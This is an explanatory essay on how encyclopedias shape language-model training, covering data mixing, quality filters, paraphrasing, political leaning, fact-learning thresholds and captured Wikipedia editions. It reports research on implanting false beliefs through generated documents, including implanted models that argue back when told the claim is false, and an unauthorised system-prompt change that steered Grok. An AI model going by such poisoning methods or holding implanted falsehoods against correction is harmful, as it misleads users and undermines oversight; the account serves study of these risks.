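Baidu could use its own encyclopedia from the start. Its paper on ERNIE (2019), an early language model, lists Baike as a training source alongside Chinese Wikipedia, Baidu's news pages and its discussion forum, with more than twice as many sentences from Baike as from Wikipedia. Baidu offers nothing like Wikimedia's regular downloads, so other developers have to crawl Baike or find a copy that somebody else has crawled. The *South China Morning Post* reported in August 2024 that Baike had begun to block the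 crawlers of Google and Microsoft's Bing. Alibaba's first technical report on its Qwen models (2023) lists "encyclopedia" as a category of training data but does not specify which encyclopedia.

YuLan's developers disclosed more about amounts, though Zhu and colleagues don't explain in their account of the sources how they acquired the Baike text. They had 18 billion tokens of encyclopedia text from Wikipedia and Baike combined, and trained the model on it three times, more often than on text in any other category. This raised encyclopedias from about 1.1 percent of the collected text to 3.2 percent of the training text. They don't give separate figures for the two encyclopedias, so Baike's share is unknown.

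Two other choices limited what Baike could contribute. News, including the articles from China's state publisher for foreign readers, made up 8 percent of YuLan's training text, two and a half times as much as encyclopedias. Zhu and colleagues also varied the share of Chinese text during training. It was 22 percent of the first 600 billion tokens, 10 percent of the next 900 billion and 33 percent of the last 180 billion, or about 17 percent overall. A model built in Beijing therefore learned mostly from English because its developers chose that mix, without any involvement from Baidu's editors or censors.

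### Letting software choose the mix

For years developers set mixing ratios by judgment and trial and error. Several methods now automate the choice, which reduces the developers' discretion or at least moves it somewhere less visible.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses two small models to choose the training mix for a large one. The first trains on an ordinary mix. As the second trains, the method increases the weight of any source on which the second model does worse than the first. The developers then train the large model with the average of those weights. On The Pile, a public collection that already gave Wikipedia an unusually large share, this cut Wikipedia's share from about 9 percent to about 7 and raised that of general web pages from 11 percent to 61.

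A newer method came out of the work on Olmo 3. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, train a large number of tiny models, each on a different random mix, and score every one on 52 tests of mathematics, coding and question answering. For each test *i* they then fit a formula that predicts the error from the mix *p*:

error*ᵢ*(*p*) = *cᵢ* + exp(*Aᵢ* · *p*)

The numbers in *Aᵢ* measure how much each source helps or hurts on that test. A solver finds the mix with the lowest average predicted error, with a penalty for departing far from the sources' natural proportions. The solver also limits repetition. If a source has *N* tokens, training uses *R* tokens and the developer allows *k* passes, the source's share cannot exceed *kN*/*R*.

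Chen and colleagues tested this on a collection of 64 sources and topics, in which Wikipedia's natural share was 0.16 percent. When they recalculated the whole mix from scratch, Wikipedia's share rose to 1.77 percent. When they reused some earlier results to save computation, it rose to 1.17 percent. In a training run of a trillion tokens, those shares mean 1.8 and 1.2 passes over their copy of Wikipedia. The limit was four passes, which the solver reached for web pages about mathematics. The results supported giving Wikipedia more than its natural share, but not repeating it as much as OpenAI had in 2020.

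The same calculation reduced the share of political material. Web pages and academic PDFs about politics together made up 10.4 percent of the collection, but 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the two new mixes. The full recalculation took nearly all of its political text from web pages, while the version that needed less computation took more than three-quarters from PDFs. Yet the two methods performed almost equally well, improving on the natural proportions by an average of 12.2 and 12.0 percent.

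The solver cut political pages because they did little to raise scores on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge, so no one on the project needed to have a view about politics. Several of the question-answering tests draw on Wikipedia passages, which probably increased Wikipedia's weight in the mix. Developers still choose the tests, and one who added a test of how fairly models describe disputed events would presumably get a different mix. But when two mixes score the same, the method offers no way to decide whether a model should learn about a massacre from scholars or from websites.

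Chen and colleagues measured test scores, not how their models answer political questions. Their results show that training choices can greatly change a model's sources, but not how much its answers would change as a result.

### Filters that learn from Wikipedia

A filter can extend an encyclopedia's influence on training data far beyond its own articles. To build LLaMA, Meta trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages, then discarded crawled pages that did not resemble the references. The crawled pages that passed this filter made up 67 percent of LLaMA's training text, compared with 4.5 percent for Wikipedia's own articles.

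Wikipedia editors' arguments about sources may therefore have affected LLaMA in a way they didn't intend. When editors deprecate a newspaper, its pages gradually disappear from the references, and a classifier trained later has fewer examples of that newspaper's style to count as good. The effect is probably weak, because such a classifier learns from wording and not from a list of approved sites. It could accept a deprecated tabloid's court report that read like a broadsheet's and reject a careful local blog.

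*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested a rebuilt version of GPT-3's quality filter, which had Wikipedia among its positive examples, on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter tended to favour articles from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores for professional news did not track how factually reliable the outlet was. Such a filter may therefore favour text that reads like an encyclopedia even if it hasn't been checked as an encyclopedia is supposed to be.

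Developers have since moved away from Wikipedia as the model of good text. For OLMo 2's mid-training, Walsh and colleagues combined two filters. One was trained on instructions written for chatbots and on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The other was trained on more than 400,000 web pages that Meta's Llama 3 had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. Keeping only pages that the second filter scored 3 or higher would have left 5.8 percent of the web text. They chose a threshold of 2, which left 20.3 percent and gave better results on most of their tests.

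That cut-off removed about four-fifths of the web text, and the judgments behind it came from Llama, a language model whose training data Meta hasn't released. Wikipedia may have influenced which pages Llama rates as educational, but that influence would be very hard to trace. Meta and the people who wrote the rating instructions had more say over what OLMo 2 learned from the web than any encyclopedia's editors did.

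### Rewriting the web as an encyclopedia

Developers can also make ordinary pages resemble an encyclopedia. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced WRAP, a method in which a language model paraphrases web pages before another model trains on them. One of its prompts is for high-quality English like Wikipedia's. Combining the paraphrases with the originals made training about three times faster on a noisy web collection.

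Paraphrasing a text in an encyclopedic voice can turn one person's claim into a statement of fact. Suppose that a survivor of the Kelmar Bridge shooting writes on a blog, "I was near the front and I'm sure it was the soldiers who fired first." A careful paraphrase would attribute the claim to a survivor, but a careless one would state that soldiers fired first, even though no encyclopedia had said so and no editor had weighed the sources. WRAP's developers judged their paraphrases by how well models trained on them predicted text and answered questions, and those scores might not reveal a lost attribution.

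Ettinger and colleagues tested several existing sets of rewritten web text when they chose Olmo 3's mid-training data. One set, made with WRAP's Wikipedia-style prompt, did worse than natural web pages. They left it out, along with sets that condensed pages or listed the facts in them, and kept only the set of questions and answers. This suggests that rewriting pages in an encyclopedic style isn't always worthwhile, at least when the natural pages are already good.

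Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the questions and answers based on Wikipedia. These items average fewer than 200 tokens, about a paragraph or two, so an item could easily include the first sentence of the article "Gaza genocide" without the paragraphs that qualify it.

### The politics of the training text

If developers' choices mattered most, models trained on differently curated text should differ in their opinions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* for three model families whose training sets do not overlap, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

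Most of the text was neutral. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, 3.8 percent of documents leaned left and 2.2 percent leaned right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining and mid-training sets and 4.5 to 6.3 in the post-training sets. Most labeling errors marked left-leaning texts as neutral, which would understate the imbalance. A separate count of news articles, classified by the known leaning of their outlets, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning articles wherever the data allowed a comparison.

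Ceron and colleagues next compared the text with the models on eight issues, including immigration, welfare and environmental protection. For each dataset they calculated

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) ÷ (documents in favour + documents against).

To get a comparable figure for the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They varied the wording and instructions and repeated each version 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

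That is a strong association, but Ceron and colleagues are careful not to call it a cause. Each correlation also rests on only eight points, and the pretraining and mid-training datasets match one another even more closely (0.96) than the models match their data. Olmo 3 would probably match Falcon's training text nearly as well as its own. The result fits the idea that models absorb the general leaning of English-language web text, but it can't show that a model reflects one developer's selection rather than another's.

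Three teams used different filters at different times, yet their text leaned the same way on all eight issues, which is a problem for the view that developers matter most. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has a limited effect on the overall political direction. It did change the strength of some stances. On free-market economic policy, for example, the two less curated datasets leaned about twice as far.

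The finding doesn't show that Wikipedia's editors have much influence either. Falcon's dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own website so that developers could add it separately, and it still had 2.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so the lean can arise without Wikipedia's articles. On this evidence, critics who hope to change what chatbots say about immigration by changing Wikipedia would be addressing a very small part of the problem.

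This study also tested stances rather than factual claims. A model can favour free childcare and still report accurately what it costs.

### How far post-training can override what a model learned

Post-training is the developer's most direct control because it acts on a model's answers rather than its sources. It can change those answers without changing what the model has learned. A developer who rewards the phrase "according to survivors" can stop the model from presenting thousands of claims as settled fact, even while it still assigns the survivors' account a higher probability than the alternatives.

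How deep such changes go is less certain. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 already had the same political leaning after pretraining and mid-training as in its finished form. Post-training mainly made its stances clearer and stronger, as one would expect, since the post-training data leaned the same way, but more strongly. The study therefore could not show whether post-training would override an earlier leaning if its data leaned the other way. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further training slightly shifted a model's political leaning, and others in which a shift in one language carried over to the others.

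Further training seems to change how a model responds more easily than it adds new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues trained a pretrained model on question-and-answer pairs, some of which contradicted or went beyond what it had already learned. The model learned those pairs much more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions. A developer who used this method to correct an encyclopedia's account of a few hundred events would risk making the model less reliable on other subjects.

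Documents work better than questions and answers for implanting a claim in a model. Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply false claims can be implanted. They found that training on many generated documents that take a claim for granted often made it behave much like the model's ordinary knowledge, though the method worked less well for claims that clashed with basic facts about the world. This amounts to a small extra round of pretraining, and the developer doesn't need an encyclopedia for it. Any developer could do the same for Kelmar Bridge in an afternoon, with documents that no outsider would see.

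Developers can also change a model's answers without retraining it, by adding standing instructions that it reads before each conversation. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI said that someone had changed the instructions for Grok's account on X without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, and that this broke company policy. The change took effect at once. Musk's plan to rewrite the whole of human knowledge and retrain on it would be a much slower way to get such a result, although instructions like these are easy to notice when they go wrong.

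### Where the developer's control runs out

All of these controls except the last few are blunt. Someone setting a mix decides how much Wikipedia, how many political web pages and how much mathematics to use. They do not read the article on Kelmar Bridge, and they could read only a tiny fraction of the text. Raising Wikipedia's weight increases the influence of its true and false sentences in the same proportion, while its editors still decide what those sentences say.

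A developer can target a particular claim through post-training, generated documents or instructions, but somebody first has to notice the claim and care about it. Companies notice claims about abortion, Taiwan or Gaza. Nobody at an AI company has formed an opinion about the great majority of events, people and places in an encyclopedia, so what the model says about them will depend on whatever text got through the training-data filters. If that text is one encyclopedia article and a few copies of it, the last volunteer to edit the article before the developer copied it may have had more influence on the answer than anyone at the company, although a model might not learn a claim from so few examples.

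## Whether a small, repeated corpus can fix what a model knows

Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the pretraining text for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, so its influence on such models depends on whether they learn anything from a share that small. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model can train on a source thousands of times and still remember almost none of it, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

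### Invented people in real web text

Gu and colleagues invented the people in their experiment so that the model could not learn about them from any other text. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random. Each time a biography was repeated, its five sentences appeared in a new order, each in one of five possible wordings. The rest of the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They tested the model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepting only an exact match.

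A model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. Its recall depended on their share of the mix:

| Biographies' share of the training text | Details recalled |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% or 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The jump was steeper for a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies to learn. Recall stayed near zero up to a 30 percent share and reached about 80 percent at a 40 percent share. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a jump, though they had far fewer biographies to learn and trained for much less time.

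Longer training barely helped. At a 20 percent share, Gu and colleagues trained the smallest model 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and recall was still near zero. At a 40 percent share, the same model recalled two-fifths of the details after each had appeared about 400 times. Recall depended on how often a biography came up relative to everything else, and more repeats couldn't make up for a low share.

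### Why learning starts so abruptly

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by treating a well-trained model as a store with a limited number of bits, which it fills with whatever most reduces the average training penalty. Bits used for biographies are therefore unavailable for web text.

Suppose that one biographical detail accounts for a fraction *f* of all the predictions the model has to make. Storing one bit of that detail lowers the average penalty by *f*. The value of a bit spent on web text depends on how much the model has already stored. A small model is still learning very common patterns, such as grammar and stock phrases, and each bit helps a lot. A larger model has those already and is working on rarer ones. If the lowest penalty that a model of capacity *M* can reach on web text is

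C + A/*M*^α,

where C, A and α are constants, then the next bit of web text is worth roughly Aα/*M*^(α+1). The model should store the biographical detail only if *f* is larger than that. The lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning therefore shrinks as models grow:

*f*_threshold ∝ 1/*M*^(α+1)

Below the threshold frequency, web text is a better use of the model's next bit of capacity than the invented biographies, however long training lasts. The biographies all appear equally often, so they cross the threshold together and recall rises sharply.

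*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so one with seven billion parameters could hold more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But on Gu and colleagues' account, a model with enough capacity for the whole encyclopedia may still not learn it, because there is always more web text to fill that capacity.

Gu and colleagues tested the formula by making some invented people much more common than others. The biographies were only 1 percent of this mix, and the models still learned the common ones. For each size of model, they found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80 percent. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with a measured exponent of 1.152 against a predicted 1.283, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The 30 percent threshold in the first experiment was therefore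 specific to a tiny model and a third of a million equally obscure people. An encyclopedia has no single threshold, because its facts differ in how often other texts repeat them.

### Facts from Wikipedia, and two remedies

To test whether the pattern holds for real facts, Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of structured data. It is hard to count how often a fact appears in trillions of tokens, so they used the monthly views of the related Wikipedia article as a stand-in. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models reached 60 percent accuracy at lower levels of popularity, and the relationship between model size and popularity was roughly as predicted. The test supports a threshold for real facts, but it doesn't show that models learned those facts from Wikipedia, because subjects with widely read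 articles are usually covered on many other pages too.

The theory suggests two ways to get more out of a small source, both of which make each fact more frequent. The first is to discard part of the source. When Gu and colleagues kept 56 percent of their 1.28 million biographies and repeated them more often, a model that had recalled almost nothing got 40 percent right, but recall fell back to nearly zero when they kept 62.5 percent. In another test, real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people made up a tenth of the training mix, and discarding half of them quadrupled the number of facts the model learned.

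The second remedy is to mix short versions of the same facts in with the full biographies. In the experiment, each short version was a line with a person's name, birth date and occupation. When these lines came to 30 percent of the biographies' length, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

Either remedy would give a developer some control over the encyclopedia's contents. A developer who drops half the articles has to choose which half or select them at random. A compact line works for a birth date, but a compact line about Kelmar Bridge could omit the attribution, as other kinds of rewriting can.

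### Less than a tenth of a percent

Larger models can learn from far smaller shares. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into ordinary web text to study what models memorise. The insertions made up 0.08 percent of a 100-billion-token training set and 0.016 percent of a 500-billion-token one. The researchers randomly assigned how often each text appeared, from once to 256 times, so they could compare the inserted texts fairly with texts they had left out.

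After training on 16 copies of each biography in the smaller training set, a model with eight billion parameters could complete the biographies almost perfectly when given the rest of the entry. It did much worse when given only the person's name. Users who ask a chatbot about somebody usually supply little more than the name, so the answers they get would be less accurate than the near-perfect completions suggest.

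Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is far below the frequency at which the 70-million-parameter model failed, but model size can account for the difference. The small model recalled 40 percent of details when each biography appeared about 12 times per billion tokens. Wei and colleagues' model is about 114 times larger, and by the measured exponent it should need roughly 1/235 of that frequency, or five copies in 100 billion tokens. That is in the same range as sixteen, although the two teams used different texts and tests.

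The same arithmetic gives a less reliable estimate at the scale of a real training run. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on six trillion tokens, about as many as were used to pretrain Olmo 3, would need about 65 mentions of a fact to learn it. Olmo 3's pretraining mix included the average Wikipedia page less than once, so if the estimate is even roughly right, a fact that appears only in one Wikipedia article would be far too rare for such a model to learn in pretraining.

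Mid-training may change that, because it matters when a model is trained on a text as well as how often. Wei and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts included in only one part of training. Models trained on the texts in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while those trained on them in the last quarter remembered more than a model trained on them throughout. OLMo 2's developers made encyclopedic text a much larger share of mid-training than of pretraining, and its use in mid-training could easily have a greater effect on what the model remembers.

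Forgetting is also a rival explanation for thresholds. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) suggests that a model learns a little each time it encounters a fact and then loses it, so if the next encounter comes too late, the model never retains the fact, however long it trains. Gu and colleagues' theory describes a fully trained model and leaves out timing, so it can't explain why the early texts were forgotten. If the obstacle is storage space, larger models will learn more of an encyclopedia without any deliberate effort by developers, whereas if it is forgetting, a developer can get the same effect by moving the encyclopedia to the end of training.

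Rewording helps too. When Wei and colleagues replaced identical copies of the biographies with paraphrases, the larger model became better at answering from the name alone, at least for biographies that appeared many times in its training data. Websites that paraphrase Wikipedia may therefore do more to fix its facts in a model than further training on the original article.

### How many documents state the fact

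Most real facts have other sources. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. The relationship was causal as well as correlational. The paper estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to answer questions about rare facts competitively.

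Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics and checked some 8,900 references against library databases. Where *P* is the number of parameters and *S* the number of scholarly works on the topic, the quality of the references, from 0 to 1, followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ),

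where σ is an S-shaped curve and the Greek letters are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to the earlier one). In the middle of the curve, a Llama model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher, and a topic with ten times as much literature scored about 0.08 higher. Size and topic together explained 60 percent of the variation across 16 models.

This curve rises smoothly, whereas recall of the invented biographies jumped. The two patterns needn't conflict, because Smith and colleagues also assume that a model recalls a fact only when its signal exceeds the interference from everything else the model has stored. Facts within a topic vary in frequency, so they cross that threshold one after another and average recall climbs gradually. Recall of real encyclopedia articles should follow the same pattern, so a model may recall an article's main points but nothing from its fourth paragraph.

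The largest current models have stored far more than the 2022 paper predicted. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages to test separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it. A model had stored a fact if it could supply it after reading the article up to that point. To count as knowing the fact, it had to answer two differently worded questions about each half of it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 percent at one billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion.

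Obscurity mainly affected recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-read fifth. It could recall 85 percent of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63 percent of those from the obscure ones. Letting the model reason before it answered narrowed that gap. Rewording a question made no significant difference, which suggests that a fact a model can recall will usually pass the rewording test for settled fact. However, recall often failed when the question was asked in reverse.

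So we can no longer safely assume that a leading model hasn't learned the facts in an obscure article. But these results don't show where the model learned them, because an article's opening lines could also prompt it to recall something it had read elsewhere. Calderon and colleagues measured whether models know what Wikipedia says, using facts with a single clear answer. They did not test whether a model would repeat one side of a dispute as plain fact.

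For a famous event such as a major war, thousands of other documents will usually outweigh Wikipedia's version, unless they copied it. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on conflicting claims tended to follow the more frequent one.

### Labelling text with its source

Developers can raise an encyclopedia's influence without repeating it. *Physics of Language Models* reports that putting the source's domain name, such as "wikipedia.org", in front of each training text greatly increased how much knowledge a model stored. The models learned which domains were rich in knowledge and prioritized them without being told which were reliable. In Gu and colleagues' terms, the label presumably helps because the model can use its limited capacity for text from that source without treating it as part of the general web.

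That makes labelling an easy way to favour a reference work, and it would work as well for Grokipedia or Baidu Baike as for Wikipedia. A domain full of factual claims would benefit whether or not the claims were true.

Signs of authority within a text seem to matter much less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their invented documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones or nobody in particular, and found no clear difference in how far a model adopted the claims. Consistency and direct restatement mattered more. An encyclopedia's reputation may therefore have little effect on what a model learns from it, while its habit of stating facts plainly, in the same terms across many articles, could have a substantial effect.

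### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues' main experiments also show how much text it takes to change one belief in a large model. With a language model's help, they wrote 40,000 documents for each false claim and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages. They then further trained Llama 3.3, a finished chatbot model with 70 billion parameters, on the mix. The invented documents came to about 20 million tokens, or about one for every 750,000 tokens in Llama 3's original training set of 15 trillion.

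Models usually began to adopt a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing a large one. Variety mattered when the researchers wanted the model to apply the claim to related questions rather than just repeat it.

Many of these beliefs were hard to dislodge. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The models kept most of the plausible falsehoods in both tests, and some argued back. Extra reasoning time made almost no difference. Belief in claims that contradicted basic science could depend on the task. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but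 identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Models hold a claim less firmly when it is supplied in the prompt than when they are trained on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept whatever facts its instructions listed. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained model was easier to argue out of its beliefs than models that had each been trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

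These experiments show that a body of text far smaller than Wikipedia can determine what a large model asserts on one point, but not that Wikipedia does so. Half of the text in the final round of training was about a single claim. An encyclopedia spreads its few billion tokens over millions of subjects, and an obscure event might get one article of a few hundred words. To reproduce the experiments' conditions, someone would have to write thousands of documents about Kelmar Bridge and get a developer to train on them last.

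The plausibility of a claim matters in both cases, though. Slocum and colleagues could implant a false claim more easily the higher the probability a model assigned it before training. A model doesn't assign a high probability to either side having fired first at a bridge in 1961, so either answer would be easy to implant.

### The facts that depend most on an encyclopedia

An encyclopedia has the most influence over a fact when few other texts mention it but training still repeats it often enough, or late enough, for the model to learn it. Examples include facts about small towns, minor politicians and half-forgotten massacres. Other sources determine a model's output on very famous facts, while a small model fails to learn facts that are too rare and may fabricate an answer. Larger models need fewer repetitions, so they can learn more of the facts that only an encyclopedia records. They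 could therefore depend on encyclopedias for more of their facts, even as Wikipedia's share of training text shrinks.

A model's recall of a fact also depends on the language of the question. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an early seven-billion-parameter OLMo model throughout its training on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its answer. By the end, the correlation between the logarithm of that count and the chance of a right answer was 0.93. The model got about 80 percent of the English questions right after about 209 billion tokens and hardly improved after that, while its accuracy in most other languages stayed well below its accuracy in English.

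Knowing a fact in English gave the model limited help in other languages. Some rare facts carried over, mostly those where the answer was a name or came from a short list, such as continents or religions. Some of the short-list answers may have been lucky guesses. Languages in the Latin alphabet gained more, since many names look the same in them as in English. An account of who fired first has no such name to carry over, so a model that learned it in English may not give it to a user who asks in Arabic or Ukrainian.

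In a language with little text online, an encyclopedia is also likely to make up a larger share of what a developer can collect. A local event may have an encyclopedia article but almost no online coverage in newspapers or books, and the English edition may not cover it. A few volunteers, or one determined group, could then write most of a model's training text about the event in that language.

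## Whether capturing an encyclopedia changes the models trained on it

Small groups have more than once controlled what a Wikipedia edition said about a subject. A faction ran the whole of Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade. In a large edition, a group may dominate a single topic. Hoaxes and machine-made text can survive without a faction wherever nobody who knows the subject reads the page. All of these have put false statements into text that developers collect, but there is far less evidence on whether models then repeat them.

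### Croatian Wikipedia under one faction

Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia both opened in February 2003 alongside an older joint Serbo-Croatian edition, and people who read one can generally read the others. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and gave it a far-right slant. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed editors from the Croatian and Serbian editions to find out why the Serbian one had largely avoided such capture (*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, 2023).

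The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known deniers' low death tolls the same weight as historians' figures. According to *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, a report by the south-east Europe research centre OBCT, the entry cited no scholarship and relied almost entirely on sensationalist articles in the right-wing press.

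Both editions were supposed to follow Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but the Croatian one lacked rules for the people who enforced that policy. As late as June 2021, its page on administrators gave no procedure for removing one, and the edition had no written policy on blocking. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. The founders had drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and for a time one of their successors was practically the only active "bureaucrat", the rank that can appoint administrators. Another successor installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", who can see the technical data that expose fake accounts. A volunteer who had worked on such cases told Kharazian and colleagues that one of these checkusers later fabricated data.

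The founders of Serbian Wikipedia made anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. One editor remembered the community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, so neither camp could appoint only its friends. This fits the earlier finding that politically mixed teams write better articles, but the comparison with Croatian Wikipedia rests on people's memories. The two communities also differed in size, with the Serbian edition averaging 318 active editors a month since 2016 and the Croatian one 181.

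Editors began complaining about the Croatian edition in about 2007. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), a report for The Signpost, describes how volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects banned Kubura, the leader of a group of editors there, in November 2020. One participant said Kubura had an "army" of fake accounts. The following June, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment by an unnamed outside expert, who concluded that ideologically driven users had dominated the edition. The expert advised the edition to choose administrators jointly with its sister editions and to consider merging with them. The expert also warned that the banned administrators might return under new names and take over again. A Foundation official conceded that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risk of dividing one language community among several encyclopedias. In the discussion below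 the article, Smallbones credited the repair to volunteers, who had spent ten years on it with little help from the Foundation.

Developers collected the Croatian edition's text during and soon after the capture. Google released multilingual BERT, an early language model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages including Croatian, in November 2018, while the Jasenovac article still had its distorted wording. For the first LLaMA models, Meta used copies of 20 editions from the summer of 2022, again including the Croatian one. New administrators were in charge by then, but the rewriting had started only recently. The presence of this text in the training data doesn't show whether it affected the models' answers. Multilingual BERT would be hard to test for such an effect because it fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation.

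### The bans on Chinese Wikipedia

A group can also gain power over an edition without being shown to have changed its articles. Hong Kong Free Press's *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) reports that the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users from all its sites and removed the privileges of 12 more. Several belonged to Wikimedians of Mainland China, an unrecognised group of nearly 300 people. The Foundation said that "infiltration" had given people access to other users' personal information and had led to physical harm for some, but it didn't describe the harm. It also warned 12 users about canvassing in elections for administrators.

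The rules that failed here were those on elections and access to private data. The banned users' group replied that the allegations lacked evidence, that the Foundation had given its members no chance to answer them, and that the complainants might have political motives. Because the Foundation kept its evidence private to protect people, outsiders can't check either account. An opinion piece in The Signpost argues that a minority had hijacked the community, citing as proof an overwhelming vote after the bans to remove links to the group's websites. The vote could equally mean that the group's supporters had left or kept quiet.

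HKFP had reported edit wars over articles on Hong Kong politics, but none of these accounts measures how much text the group changed or how long the changes lasted. So although people often mention this case alongside the Croatian one, it is much weaker evidence that captured text reached anyone's training data.

### One subject in a large edition

English Wikipedia is far too big for a faction to run, and it has the rules on administrators that the Croatian edition lacked. Yet in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) accused a handful of its editors of distorting this one field of history for a decade. The two historians examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion and dispute pages. They alleged that the editors had minimised Polish antisemitism, exaggerated Polish rescue of Jews and overstated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis,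 following an account that Polish nationalists favour and most specialists reject.

In an earlier case in the same field, English Wikipedia falsely reported for about 15 years, until 2019, that the Germans had gassed many thousands of Poles at a death camp in Warsaw. The camp existed, but historians have found no evidence of mass gassing there. The journalist Omer Benjakob called the claim Wikipedia's longest hoax.

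Editors denied Grabowski and Klein's charges against them. They said the essay misrepresented their edits and relied on the account of a rival whom Wikipedia had banned for harassment. The Arbitration Committee took up the dispute because of the essay. Bri (2023) explains in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* that the committee judged only conduct, as it usually does, and took no position on the history or on the essay's claims about it. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, the committee barred from the topic two editors accused of skewing the record and a third who had tried to correct the distortions but had been uncivil. Klein criticised the policy of not ruling on content.

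She has a point, since the content rules already favoured good scholarship and no group had the job of applying them to the articles. The committee did tighten the sourcing rule. If someone now removes a source that isn't a scholarly article, an academic book or the work of a reputable institution, nobody may put it back without getting agreement. This replaced a similar but discretionary restriction from a 2019 case. Volunteers still had to repair the articles sentence by sentence.

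The word "capture" is harder to apply here than in the Croatian case. The losing side in almost any argument, including the one over the "Gaza genocide" article, can say that a clique has seized the page. The charge is stronger if a group has kept out sources that the rules allow or let in sources that the rules forbid, which is part of what the two historians allege.

National editions can also disagree sharply without being captured by a clique. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) compared articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. Of 119 sources cited in the Romanian, Hungarian and English editions, only two appeared in more than one edition. A language model judged from the surrounding text which side each citation supported, and human readers mostly agreed with its judgments. In the Romanian article, 91 percent of citations supported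 the Romanian account. In the Hungarian article, 23 percent supported the Romanian account and 25 percent the Hungarian one.

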